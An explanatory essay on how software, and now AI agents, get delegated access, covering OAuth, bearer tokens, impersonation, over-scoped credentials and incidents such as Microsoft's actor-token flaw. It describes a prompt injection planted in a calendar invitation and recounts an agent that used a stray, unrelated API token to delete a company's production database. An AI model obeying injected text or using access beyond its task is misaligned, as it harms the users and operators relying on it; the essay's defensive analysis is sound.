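# What past failures of credential delegation teach about AI agents that act for users

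## How software gets permission to act for a person

Credential delegation means giving a program a way to act in someone's name at a service that would otherwise deny it access. Budgeting sites use it to read customers' bank transactions, and printing services use it to fetch photos from customers' online albums. A credential is anything a party presents to prove identity or permission, such as a password, key, ticket or token. People have let software act for them by handing over credentials for about half a century, and all the methods they have used have been abused and misconfigured. AI agents now rely on the same methods. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions for a user or an organisation and carries them out by calling tools, which are functions such as "send email".

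Suppose Alice asks an AI agent to move Thursday's project meeting to Friday and email the attendees. An online provider hosts her calendar and mailbox, while a different company, the operator, runs the agent on its own servers. Alice, the operator and the agent are all principals, meaning people, organisations or programs in whose name requests are sent. The provider's resource servers hold the calendar and mailbox and decide whether to accept a request. A separate authorization server records Alice's decision to let the agent act for her. This recorded decision is called the grant, and the authorization server issues tokens based on it. Each token has a scope, a label for the operations it permits.

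### The password problem

The crudest way for the agent to reach Alice's calendar is to log in with her password. Third-party websites used to work this way, and OAuth, the open standard most online services now use to delegate access, was created to stop it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems. The third-party site had to store the password for later use, typically in clear text. It could then reach everything the password gave access to, and the user could not limit it to certain data, such as photos, or to a single week. A break-in at any one site exposed the password and all the data it protected. Users could cut off one site only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. The draft successor, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), adds that people reuse passwords, so a leak at one service can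 open accounts at unrelated services.

OAuth gives the program its own credential, but the 2012 standard kept an exception for highly trusted programs, which could take the user's password once and exchange it for a token. In *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues now forbid this. They argue that even when an honest program handles passwords, it creates more places where they can leak and trains users to type them where they shouldn't. The OAuth 2.1 draft omits the exception.

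The habit of sharing credentials has come back with agents anyway. According to *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), it has quickly become common for people to give agents their personal and workplace credentials.

### The authorization-code flow

OAuth offers several ways to get a token, and the authorization-code flow is the one that fits Alice's case. Before Alice is involved, the operator registers the agent with the provider's authorization server and supplies a redirect address, the web address to which Alice's browser should return. OAuth calls the program requesting access the "client", so the operator receives a public client identifier and, normally, a private client secret. The rest of the flow has six steps.

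1. *Request.* Alice clicks a button to connect her account. The agent's software generates a random string of 43 to 128 characters, the code verifier, and keeps it. From the verifier it computes a code challenge:

   $$\text{challenge} = \text{BASE64URL}(\text{SHA-256}(\text{verifier}))$$

SHA-256 is a one-way function, so anyone with the verifier can compute the challenge, but nobody can feasibly recover the verifier from the challenge. BASE64URL only rewrites the result in characters that are safe in a web address. The software then sends Alice's browser to the authorization server with the client identifier, the redirect address, the challenge and the scopes it is requesting.

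2. *Consent screen.* Alice logs in at the authorization server, so her password never reaches the agent. A page names the agent and the permissions it has asked for. Google offers a mail scope with the description "Send email on your behalf", and also a far wider one that lets a program read, send and permanently delete all of a user's mail. The calendar permissions in Google's *CalendarScopes*, a reference page for programmers, have the same spread: one scope covers viewing and editing events, another covers sharing and permanently deleting whole calendars. Alice's errand needs only the narrower scope of each pair. If she agrees, the server records the grant.

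3. *Code.* The authorization server sends the browser back to the redirect address with an authorization code attached. The code opens nothing at the calendar. It is a claim slip for a token, and a short-lived one: Hardt and colleagues recommend a maximum of ten minutes. If anyone presents the code a second time, the server must refuse under the 2012 standard, and should also cancel any tokens it has already issued for that code.

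4. *Exchange.* The agent's software now contacts the authorization server directly, without the browser, and presents the code, the verifier and the client secret. The server recomputes the challenge from the verifier and compares it with the one from step 1. A thief who copied the code out of the browser's history has no verifier and gets nowhere. If everything matches, the server returns an access token and, if its policy allows, a refresh token.

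5. *API call.* An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a service accepts from programs. The agent sends the calendar API a request to change the time of the event, with the access token in the header, and then sends the mail API its message to the attendees. Each resource server checks that the token is genuine and in date, and that its scope covers the operation. Some servers do this by asking the authorization server about the token; others verify a digital signature on a token that contains the permissions itself. One token can cover both calendar and mail if Alice approved both, but a token for the calendar alone will not open her contacts, to take Google's own example.

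6. *Refresh.* Access tokens expire soon, often within the hour. The agent's software then presents the refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new access token with the same scope or a narrower one. Alice need not be there.

The agent's software sends the access token with every request, so that token expires quickly to limit the damage if someone steals it. The refresh token may last for months, but the software sends it only to the authorization server.

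The table shows what each party holds or learns as the steps go by.

| Step | Alice and her browser | AI agent | Authorization server | Resource servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Scopes and challenge, in passing | Client secret, code verifier | Agent's registration, challenge, scopes requested | Alice's data, no trace of the agent |
| Consent | Password, list of permissions approved | Nothing new | Grant linking Alice, the agent and the scopes | Nothing new |
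| Code | Code, in passing | Code | Code, tied to the agent and the challenge | Nothing new |
| Exchange | Nothing new | Access token, refresh token | Record behind the tokens | Nothing new |
| API call | Changed event, sent email | Data in the servers' replies | Nothing, unless a resource server asks about the token | Access token, the request itself |
| Refresh | Nothing new | New access token | Record behind the new token | Nothing until the next call |

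Alice's actual instruction appears only in the agent's column, and only implicitly. The calendar server can verify that the agent may edit her events, but not that she wanted one meeting moved by one day.

### Bearer tokens and API keys

The access token in this flow is usually a bearer token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can. The calendar server checks the token but not who sent it, so a stranger who found the token in a log file would get the same response as Alice's agent.

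Security therefore depends on keeping the token secret. Encryption protects the token in transit, but not a copy that the agent's own software wrote to disk, and NIST reports that tokens and keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. A stronger design, the sender-constrained token, also requires the sender to prove knowledge of a separate secret, typically a cryptographic key, so a stolen token is useless by itself. Lodderstedt and colleagues and the 2.1 draft recommend this design but do not require it, so a service that accepts plain bearer tokens still complies.

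An API key is a simpler credential, a fixed string that a service gives to a developer or customer and that a program sends with each call. Like an access token, it works for whoever holds it. An access token from the flow above can be traced to a particular user's grant and has a scope and an expiry date, but a key usually comes from a settings page, with no consent screen, and works until somebody deletes or replaces it. NIST describes API keys as giving broad, unscoped access, which is usually the case, though some services let customers restrict a key to certain functions. If the operator's key were the only credential in Alice's errand, the service's records would identify the operator and contain nothing about Alice.

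OAuth also lets a program get a token without involving a user. The program presents its own credentials, and the token covers resources that it controls or that were arranged earlier. Google's service accounts work this way. The account belongs to the application, and no end user has to consent. This suits a nightly backup job, but when an agent acting for Alice uses such a token, the link to her is lost unless the operator records it somewhere else.

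API keys remain popular because they are quick to set up. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), 45.6% of organisations use shared API keys for their agents, while only 21.9% treat agents as principals with their own identities.

### What an AI agent adds

A calendar server treats an AI agent like any other client. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity-standards body, South (2025) argues that existing OAuth works well for agents inside a single organisation's systems while the user waits for the result, but may fall short when agents cross organisational boundaries or work unattended. Otsuka and colleagues go much further and want identity infrastructure for agents designed from first principles. South's view looks right for an errand like Alice's, because the agent can get its tokens through the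 existing flow and the problems start after it has them.

When Alice presses "move to Friday" in an ordinary calendar app, the app sends the one request its author programmed for that button. South points out that a click of this kind is a clear, auditable record of what the user intended. An agent instead gets an instruction in ordinary language, and at run time it has to work out which meeting Alice means, find a free hour, decide who counts as an attendee and compose the email. It might edit the event, or delete it and create a new one. It might search her mailbox for the thread in which somebody ruled out Friday mornings. Alice approved a set of operations at the consent screen before any of these choices came up.

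The agent also reads text that strangers wrote. Anyone who can send Alice an invitation can attempt prompt injection, in which a language model treats text in a page, message or file as an instruction. The model receives Alice's request and the invitation's description as the same kind of input, and nothing in that input reliably marks whose words have authority. Suppose the sender writes in the description that any assistant reading it should send the attendee list to an outside address. If the model complies, its request reaches the mail server with a genuine token that is in date and within scope. The request passes every check in the six steps without anyone having stolen a credential.

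An agent can also start other agents, and each may exist for only a few seconds. If Alice's agent starts a second one to draft the emails, that agent needs access too. Otsuka and colleagues note that the same configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances. If the operator registered the agent only once, all of those instances present the same client identifier, which identifies the product but is little help to an investigator trying to find which run moved Alice's meeting. The refresh token can outlive that run by months. NIST observes that not everyone who deploys short-lived agents realises that the credentials should be short-lived too.

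Suppose the meeting lands on the wrong day, or an email goes to the wrong person. Alice will want to know who acted: the agent, a helper it started, or a stranger with a copy of its token. The provider's log can distinguish the agent from Alice only if the agent used its own credential (delegation) rather than hers (impersonation). She will also want to know for whom it acted, because someone else may have written the text that triggered it, and within what limits, because permission to "edit events" covers much more than one meeting. Most urgently, she will want to know how to stop it before it acts again, preferably without changing her password and cutting off everything else that depends on that password.

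## Delegation and impersonation

How Alice gives her agent access determines whether she can tell its actions from her own, and whether she can stop it without locking herself out. In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from an industry group called the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues explain the difference with a nightclub where each member has a secret code to get in. A member who can't go one evening gives her code to a friend, who uses it to enter. To keep the friend out later, the member has to change the code, which cancels her own way in too. The club also can't tell which of them came in, because both used the same code.

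Bucci and colleagues call this impersonation. An arrangement counts as delegation only if the owner can withdraw the delegate's permission separately from any other she has given, and the service can attribute each use of that permission to the delegate. Sharing of this kind is impersonation even when the friend is honest and the member gladly consents, although the word usually suggests deceit.

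The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation slightly differently. It defines an impersonator as a principal that is indistinguishable from another within some set of rights, while a delegate keeps its own identity. The definition leaves out withdrawal. An impersonator's access can also be narrow, brief or limited to a single use, according to the standard. A program with a read-only token that expires in an hour is therefore still impersonating Alice if the token identifies only her. The limits reduce the harm the program can do, but they don't help anyone trace that harm to the program.

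### Harder cases

A manager gives her assistant her email password so that he can answer routine messages. Everyone in the office knows, and she has told him exactly which messages to handle. This is still impersonation, because the mail server records every message as hers and she can end his access only by changing the password. If the company instead gives the assistant his own login, with permission to send from her mailbox, the arrangement meets both conditions, even though he does the same work and she trusts him no more or less than before.

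Screen scraping by bank-account aggregators is a less clear-cut case, but it fails both conditions. An aggregator collects transactions for budgeting apps, and when it screen scrapes, it logs in with the customer's online banking username and password and copies what is there. If the budgeting app has a "disconnect" button, the button only asks the aggregator to stop. The password keeps working until the customer changes it, which cuts off every app that uses it, so the customer cannot withdraw one app's access separately. Attribution is murkier. According to American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux*, Wells Fargo and PNC Bank told one aggregator, Trustly, to stop scraping, so the banks evidently knew that it was at work. But a bank that recognises an aggregator's traffic may still be unable to establish whether the customer or the aggregator made a particular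 disputed login.

A browser agent is an AI agent that operates websites by clicking and typing as a person would. Alice logs in to an online shop and lets the agent take over the open window. The site recognises her browser by a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each request, and the cookie is the same whether she or the agent clicks. South considers it nearly impossible for a service to tell the two apart. Alice can close the agent at any time, which in a sense withdraws its access, but this happens on her own computer and doesn't involve the shop. If she logs out at the shop, she ends her own session as well.

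If the agent runs in a separate browser on the operator's servers, some sites will list that session separately and let Alice end it. This meets the condition about withdrawal but not the one about attribution, because the shop records both sessions as Alice. A proposed standard called Web Bot Auth would have the agent's platform sign its web requests cryptographically. The shop could then recognise the platform, but the agent would still have full access to Alice's account.

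### One name or two in the token

The agent that went through the authorization-code flow has its own credential and a grant that Alice can cancel, both of which suggest delegation. The calendar server may still be unable to tell the agent's calls from Alice's, because it receives only the token, and the authorization server determines what the token contains. South reports that services often log an agent's calls in a way that makes them indistinguishable from the user's own.

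Access tokens often take the form of a JSON Web Token, a short document, usually signed, made up of named statements called claims. A token for Alice's errand that names only Alice might contain this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://calendar.example.com",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "scope": "calendar.events",
  "sub": "alice@example.com"
}
```

The `iss` claim identifies the server that issued the token, `aud` the service it is for, and `exp` the moment it expires. The `sub` claim, short for subject, identifies the person whose authority the token represents. Jones and colleagues define a further claim, `act`, for the actor, meaning the party now using that authority. With it the token becomes:

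```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://calendar.example.com",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "scope": "calendar.events",
  "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "meeting-agent@operator.example"
  }
}
```

Both tokens allow the same operations on the same calendar, but they differ in what the calendar server can determine and log.

| Question | Token with Alice in `sub` | Token with Alice in `sub` and the agent in `act` |
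|---|---|---|
| Whose authority is it? | Alice's | Alice's |
| Who sent the request? | Apparently Alice | The agent, for Alice |
| Can the server apply a stricter rule to the agent than to Alice? | No, it can't tell them apart | Yes, for example by refusing deletions |
| What can the log record? | "Alice moved the event" | "The agent moved the event for Alice" |
| Which run of the agent was it? | Unknown | Unknown, unless each run has its own identifier |
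| Did Alice ask for this change? | Unknown | Unknown |

The agent's software can get the token with both names through token exchange, which Jones and colleagues standardise. It sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents Alice, and an actor token, which represents the agent. The server validates both and issues a new token. If the software sends only Alice's token, the new token lets the agent impersonate her rather than act as her delegate. Alice's token may also contain a `may_act` claim, which names the agent as allowed to act for her. The server can check this claim before it issues the new token.

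Sending both tokens doesn't guarantee that the returned token will name both parties, because the standard leaves that to the authorization server. In the draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) observes that existing specifications supply the `act` claim but no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types, which the draft aims to provide. One `act` claim can also contain another, so a token can list several agents in sequence. A simpler claim, `client_id`, contains the agent's client identifier. A calendar server that logs it can at least distinguish the agent from Alice's ordinary calendar app, provided the two have different identifiers.

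An `act` claim also meets only half of the test, because the provider still has to build a way to withdraw the agent's access separately. Token exchange doesn't tightly link the input tokens to the output token, so the agent's new token may keep working after Alice's provider cancels the original. If the new token is a bearer token and a stranger copies it, the log will attribute the stranger's requests to the agent.

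### Microsoft's actor tokens

A token can name both parties and still fail as delegation. *One Token to rule them all*, by the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema, describes such a token, which he investigated in Microsoft's Entra ID in July 2025. Organisations use Entra ID to manage their users' accounts and permissions, and each has its own directory, called a tenant.

Microsoft's hosted email service, Exchange Online, sometimes has to act for a user at another Microsoft service. To do so, it obtained an "actor token" from an old internal system. This token was signed, identified Exchange and lasted 24 hours. Exchange then put it inside a second, unsigned token, which Exchange wrote itself and which named the user. One actor token therefore let Exchange act as any user in the organisation until it expired. The receiving service would treat each request as coming from whichever user Exchange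 had named, even if that user wasn't logged in and hadn't asked for anything.

Almost every control that would normally limit such a token was missing. Entra ID kept no log when it issued one, and it had no record of the wrappers either, because Exchange wrote them without contacting it. Nobody could revoke a leaked token, so the organisation had to wait for it to expire. The tokens also bypassed Conditional Access, which organisations use to set conditions for access, such as an approved device. The only remaining place to find a record of a token's use was the logs of the service that received the request, but customers had no log of individual requests to the Azure AD Graph API, an older interface to the directory.

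The tokens were designed to work this way, but the Azure AD Graph API also had a flaw. The signed token and the unsigned wrapper each specified a tenant, and the API didn't properly check that they matched. Mollema found this while testing variations. He changed the tenant in a wrapper to another of his test tenants and expected a refusal, but got an error indicating that the user didn't exist there. When he named a user who did exist, the API returned the data.

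With a token from his own test organisation, he could therefore impersonate a user in practically any other, probably except those in the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for certain countries. That user could be a Global Administrator, who has full control of a tenant. With that access, an intruder could have reached the organisation's email, files and cloud servers.

Reading directory data in this way left no trace in the victim's tenant. Changes usually produced an entry in the audit log, but it showed the impersonated administrator's sign-in name next to Exchange's display name. To somebody who didn't know about actor tokens, the change would have looked like the administrator's own work. Mollema published a query that searches for this mismatch, but a match doesn't prove an intrusion, because Microsoft's products also used actor tokens for legitimate tasks such as creating certain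 groups.

So the tokens met neither condition for delegation. An organisation couldn't withdraw them or reliably tell from its log who had acted. Yet they contained a field called `trustedfordelegation`, which was set to true for many of Microsoft's own applications.

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and by 17 July Microsoft had deployed a fix worldwide. On 6 August Microsoft also stopped applications from using credentials stored in a tenant to request actor tokens for the Azure AD Graph API, which in effect limited the tokens to its internal services. Microsoft's public record of the flaw, *Azure Entra Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), lists it as CVE-2025-55241, with a severity score of 10.0 out of 10, corrected from 9.0. The record lists no exploitation and no action for customers to take. Tom Gallagher of Microsoft's security response centre told The Stack, a technology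 news site, that the company had found no evidence of abuse. There is no sign that this is wrong, but it rests on Microsoft's internal records, and customers had no request logs to check it against.

The July fix addressed the missing tenant check. If that check had always been there, a leaked actor token would have given access to one organisation instead of nearly all of them, but its holder could still have impersonated any user there for a day, with no issuance log and no way for an administrator to revoke it. If Entra ID had been required to sign the wrapper, Exchange would have had to request a signature for each user, and Entra ID could have logged or refused the request. Changing the tenant afterwards would have invalidated the signature, so the missing check in one old API would have done far less damage. Mollema likewise doubts that the impact could have been so large, with so little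 evidence left behind, if the tokens had had ordinary security measures.

Microsoft already knew about the design problem. Six days before the report, Kannan (2025), one of its deputy security chiefs, described in *Enhancing Microsoft 365 security by eliminating high-privilege access* how applications could assume any user's identity within a service "without providing any proof of user context". More than 200 engineers had worked on removing such access and had dealt with over 1,000 cases. Mollema complains that Microsoft has never disclosed how many services still use the old tokens. Microsoft had also planned to retire the Azure AD Graph API and had announced that the API would return an error to every application after 30 June 2025, but it was still answering Mollema's requests two weeks later.

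The case did not involve AI agents, but a company that runs agents for many customers could easily reproduce it by giving its software one powerful service credential and letting the software fill in the customer's name on each request. The receiving service would then receive the name but no evidence that the customer had authorised anything.

### Agents that log in as their users

Individuals who let an agent impersonate them usually hand it a password, which is much simpler than forging a wrapper. The August 2026 NIST post reports that this has become common and objects to it in all circumstances. A service can hold someone accountable for a transaction only if it has verified who is carrying it out and what that party may do, and a shared credential prevents it from verifying who is acting. NIST is most concerned about financial transactions and health information, where the people involved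 need records that nobody can later disown. If Alice's agent pays a bill with her banking password and she disputes the payment, the bank's log shows a login by Alice, just as it would if she had paid the bill herself.

The post draws on public comments on a NIST concept paper from February 2026. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk by one of the post's two authors. NIST's description of sharing credentials with agents as "common" is an impression from those comments and from talking to the industry, and NIST gives no figure for how many people do it.

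Users can also give an agent their identity without typing a password. Many people run agents on their own computers to write code or build presentations and spreadsheets. On an ordinary computer, a program that Alice starts runs under her user account. An agent she starts can therefore open her files and run commands with her permissions, and the computer's records attribute those commands to her. NIST objects that the agent impersonates the user and has far more access than it needs. Local agents also make it difficult for an employer to keep a central list of the agents its staff run.

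NIST recommends confining local agents, for instance in a sandbox, where an agent can run code without reaching the rest of the machine. This limits the damage an agent can do, but doesn't by itself distinguish the agent from its user. If the sandbox contains Alice's email login, the mail server will still treat the agent as Alice. Giving the agent a separate user account would make its actions on the computer easier to tell apart from Alice's, and she could disable that account while keeping her own.

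An agent may also acquire a password halfway through a task. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data, has a feature called elicitation, which lets the software pause and ask the user for more information. For example, if Alice has two project meetings on Thursday, the software can ask which one she means. It could also use the feature to ask for her password. The protocol's documentation warns against using elicitation for sensitive information, but a user could still answer such a request.

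NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates them. Bucci and colleagues are less confident in this remedy because proving an identity usually depends on keeping a secret, and they doubt that a language model can keep one from somebody who asks cleverly enough. They describe a proposal by their editor, Alan Karp, for a separate program without AI that holds the secrets and uses them at the agent's request, so the agent can't reveal them. The program can also block dangerous requests. This looks compatible with what NIST wants, as long as the program identifies the agent to the service instead of logging in as the user. Even without such a program, leaking the agent's own credential is less serious than leaking the user's password.

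### Why people keep sharing passwords

An agent can do some tasks only by impersonating the user. Suppose Alice asks the agent to book a dental appointment, and the dentist's website has a login page but no API or consent screen. The agent can log in as Alice or leave the job to her. Budgeting apps were in much the same position. According to PYMNTS's *Data Aggregators Push Secure Access as Rule 1033 Rewrite Looms*, data aggregators built a business on moving customers' data when banks didn't always offer easy ways to do it. Screen scraping was a poor method, but it let customers use their own data in ways their banks had made difficult.

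Older services are also awkward to convert. Most require a requester to have a recognised account, and Bucci and colleagues think it impractical to create and delete accounts for short-lived agents. They expect MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to such services, to fall back on a longer-lived identity, such as the user's. Jones and colleagues treat impersonation as a legitimate choice for some systems. One advantage is that a service whose software predates the `act` claim needs no changes to accept a token that names only Alice.

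A ban on delegation also fails to keep other parties out. Bucci and colleagues give the example of Alice, who shares a file with Bob by adding him to its list of permitted users. Bob wants his colleague Carol to see it too, but only Alice can add her, and Alice is away. Bob will probably lend Carol his login. This gives her access to everything the login opens, though she needs only one file, and the record attributes her actions to Bob. Similarly, if Bob can't delegate a single permission to a program, the program has to use his credentials, and the service can't tell that the requests came from a program.

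These arguments are strongest when only the person who shares the password is likely to suffer. A botched dental booking mostly affects Alice. With a bank transfer or a medical record, other people rely on knowing who acted, so her convenience is a weaker reason to leave them uncertain.

NIST accepts that telling people to stop sharing credentials won't be enough. It writes that for consumers the "secure path" must also be the "easy path", or credential sharing will keep spreading. The history of the aggregators fits this. American Banker reports that banks are moving against screen scraping as they build dedicated interfaces for outside developers, which give the aggregators an alternative. What banks will have to offer is still unsettled in the United States. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) reports that the consumer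 finance regulator sent a new proposal on access to bank data for White House review in the summer of 2026.

The easy and secure path is further off for AI agents that act for consumers. Major banks are trying to keep agents out of customers' accounts, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* think this could lead to litigation. FIDO, a standards body for logins, is looking at ways to give an agent its own means of authentication, tied to the user's identity. NIST describes that work as in its early phases.

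## Permissions wider than the task

An agent can have its own credential, which Alice can cancel at any time, and still have far more authority than her task needs. A credential is over-scoped when it grants more permission, or lasts longer, than the task requires. Over-scoping violates the principle of least privilege, which is that a program should have only the permissions its job needs. Bucci and colleagues trace this principle to the 1970s.

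A credential can allow more operations than the task needs (deleting events when the task is to move one), cover more resources (every calendar Alice has) or last longer. Limiting one of these does not limit the others. For example, a token restricted to a single calendar may never expire.

### Alice's errand in numbers

Suppose Alice's agent has to find Thursday's meeting, change its date, and email six attendees. According to *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), Google's calendar API offers 37 methods (kinds of request, such as "delete event") and Gmail's offers 79. The task needs about three: list events, change an event, and send a message. Suppose also that Alice has 400 events and 20,000 emails, the task takes two minutes, and the refresh token lasts six months.

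| | Alice's errand | Google's narrower scopes | Full calendar and mail access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | List events, change one, send mail | View, edit and delete events; send mail | Also share or delete whole calendars; read and permanently delete mail |
| Resources | 1 event, 6 recipients | 400 events, any recipient | 400 events, 20,000 emails, any recipient |
| Time | 2 minutes | 6 months | 6 months |

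The narrower scopes remove the most dangerous operations and keep the agent out of her old mail. They still let it edit 399 unrelated events and email anyone, for about 130,000 times as long as the job takes. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) attributes this to the fact that a scope specifies an operator, such as "edit events", but not its operands, such as which event and which date.

The excess also changes while the agent works. *CreepScope* (2026) provides a way to express this. Let $H_t$ be everything the agent can do at step $t$ of a task with $T$ steps, and $N_t$ the least it needs at that step. Then

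$$\text{excess now} = H_t \setminus N_t, \qquad \text{excess for good} = H_t \setminus (N_t \cup N_{t+1} \cup \dots \cup N_T)$$

The first set contains the permissions the agent doesn't need right now, and the second contains those it will never need again. While the agent is looking for the meeting, its permission to send mail is only in the first set. Once it has moved the event, its permission to edit events is in both. After it sends the last email, it no longer needs any of its permissions, but it keeps them for six months unless somebody revokes them.

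### Why credentials end up too broad

Some services don't offer a permission as narrow as the task. Slack's standard permission to send a message typically lets an app write to anyone in the workspace. Where narrow permissions, or scopes, exist, developers may struggle to find them. Zhu and colleagues found that 24 of the 37 calendar methods accept more than one scope, and that scope names don't reliably show which scope is wider. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) quotes Google's documentation, which covers 517 APIs and leaves the choice among accepted scopes "to the developer".

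Developers also have a reason to request more permissions than a program needs. Extra permissions don't stop the program from working, but missing ones do, and then users complain. The temptation is stronger with agents, because a developer can't list in advance what users will ask for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that the flexibility that makes an agent valuable also tempts developers to give it a broad set of tools and credentials at the start.

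Defaults and shortcuts add to the excess. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) compares the permissions that developers gave 789 serverless applications, which run on a cloud provider's machines on demand, with those their functions appeared to need. The average application had 683 permissions and needed 2.4. The median application had nine and needed one, which is a better guide to ordinary practice because a few sweeping grants push up the average. Many of those grants used wildcards, which stand for every operation of some kind. Applications with wildcards could have done without 98.7% of their permissions, compared with 61.8% for the rest.

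*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol, describes MCP servers that request more scopes as they gain features and keep those scopes after the features are removed. An agent can also gain new abilities without being granted new permissions. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), almost all the applications that connect agents to MCP servers enable new tools automatically. If a server update adds a tool for deleting code repositories and the existing credential allows deletion, the agent can use the tool at once.

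### Measurements, from phones to agents

On early Android phones, users installing an app had to accept all the permissions it requested or cancel the installation. Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011), in *Android Permissions Demystified*, checked whether apps used the permissions they requested. Android's documentation did not fully specify which permission each API call required, so the team modified Android to log its permission checks and ran automated tests that covered 85% of the API. Their tool, Stowaway, then listed the API calls in each app and compared the permissions those calls required with the ones the app had requested.

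About a third of the 940 apps requested permissions they didn't need. More than half of those apps had just one unnecessary permission, and only 6% had more than four. Felt and colleagues concluded that developers were trying to follow least privilege but failing because they lacked information. Android's documentation gave permission requirements for 78 methods, but testing showed that 1,259 methods had them.

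Five years later the results from smart homes were worse, and developers could do less about it. In *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications*, Fernandes, Jung and Prakash analysed the source code of 499 apps for Samsung's SmartThings platform. They found that 55% did not use all the device operations that their requested permissions allowed, and that 42% received permissions they had neither explicitly requested nor used. The platform caused much of this. A battery-monitoring app might request only the battery level, but if the user selected a door lock as one of the devices to monitor, SmartThings gave the app access to everything the lock could do. The researchers planted a new door code through an existing app that had never requested access to lock codes. Sixty-eight apps already had features that relied on permissions they hadn't requested, so withholding those permissions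 would have broken them.

OAuth on the web has the same problem. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites work by Dimova and colleagues, who found that 18.5% of deployments requested unnecessary scopes.

Zhu and colleagues examined connectors, the links through which ChatGPT and Claude reach a user's accounts at other services. They compared the permissions each connector requested with the smallest set that would support the actions it offered. Six of the nine connectors they list requested permissions beyond that set.

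| Connector | Methods its permissions allowed | Methods allowed by the smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT: Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT: Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT: Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude: Google file storage | 45 | 27 |
| Claude: Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors could only read data, yet they requested permission to change and delete emails and events. Claude's extra permissions for Google files came from an optional scope that also allowed changes and deletion. These findings date from late 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since. The findings also understate the problem, because Zhu and colleagues compared each connector's permissions with everything it could do for any user. Claude's Gmail connector was allowed 32 methods, the same number as in the smallest set that would cover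 all its functions, but a single request might need only one or two.

*SkillScope* (2026), a larger survey, reports that 6,590 of 68,312 agent skills (reusable packages of instructions and code) were over-privileged, just under 10%. The percentage isn't comparable with Android's 33%, because SkillScope looks for actions that go beyond the user's current task, while Stowaway looked for permissions an app never used.

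Extra permissions in an Android app mostly went unused unless an attacker took over the app, because the app's own code didn't use them, but an AI agent may start using extra permissions without any attacker. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios in which a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases.

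### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, used a permission its task didn't require to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. According to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

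The agent found a Railway API token on the user's machine and used it to delete the volume that held the production database. The deletion took about nine seconds, and the backups seemed to be gone too.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, says the company had created the token to manage web domains. But the token gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. It allowed deletion as well as domain changes, covered production as well as staging, and was still valid on disk long after anyone had needed it there.

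Crane complained that Railway hadn't confined the token to one environment or asked for confirmation. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab points out that the company did offer tokens for a single workspace or project, which customers could limit further to one environment. But Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that "the path of least resistance" led to the widest token. Each side had an interest in blaming the other, so their agreement about what the token could do is good evidence.

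A token limited to staging would have prevented the loss. However, the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where a program can act, and only Railway's OAuth option, meant for third-party apps, lets users grant permissions individually. If PocketOS needed to manage domains in production, a token for that environment might still have been able to delete the production database.

Railway's API also deleted data immediately, although its dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion. Railway recovered the data from separate disaster backups within 30 minutes after its chief executive and Crane got in touch. Crane says the disruption lasted 30 hours. The API now delays deletions by 48 hours too. A delay protects customers even when a token grants too much access, but it only works for actions that a service can hold back or reverse. If Alice's agent emails the wrong people, her provider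 can't retrieve the messages.

Crane also published the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own earlier behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, but the token would have allowed the deletion whatever the cause.

### Consent as a limit

A consent screen should let the user refuse an over-broad request, but it fails if the user misjudges who is asking. In May 2017, many Gmail users received an email inviting them to open a shared document. The link led to Google's real consent page, where an app named "Google Docs" requested permission to manage their email and contacts. An outsider had registered the app. When a user clicked "Allow", Google issued a genuine token, which the app used to send the same invitation to the user's contacts. Google stopped the worm within about an hour and estimated that it had affected fewer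 than 0.1% of Gmail users. Reading the screen carefully didn't help much, because Google had no check to stop an outsider from giving an app the name of a Google product.

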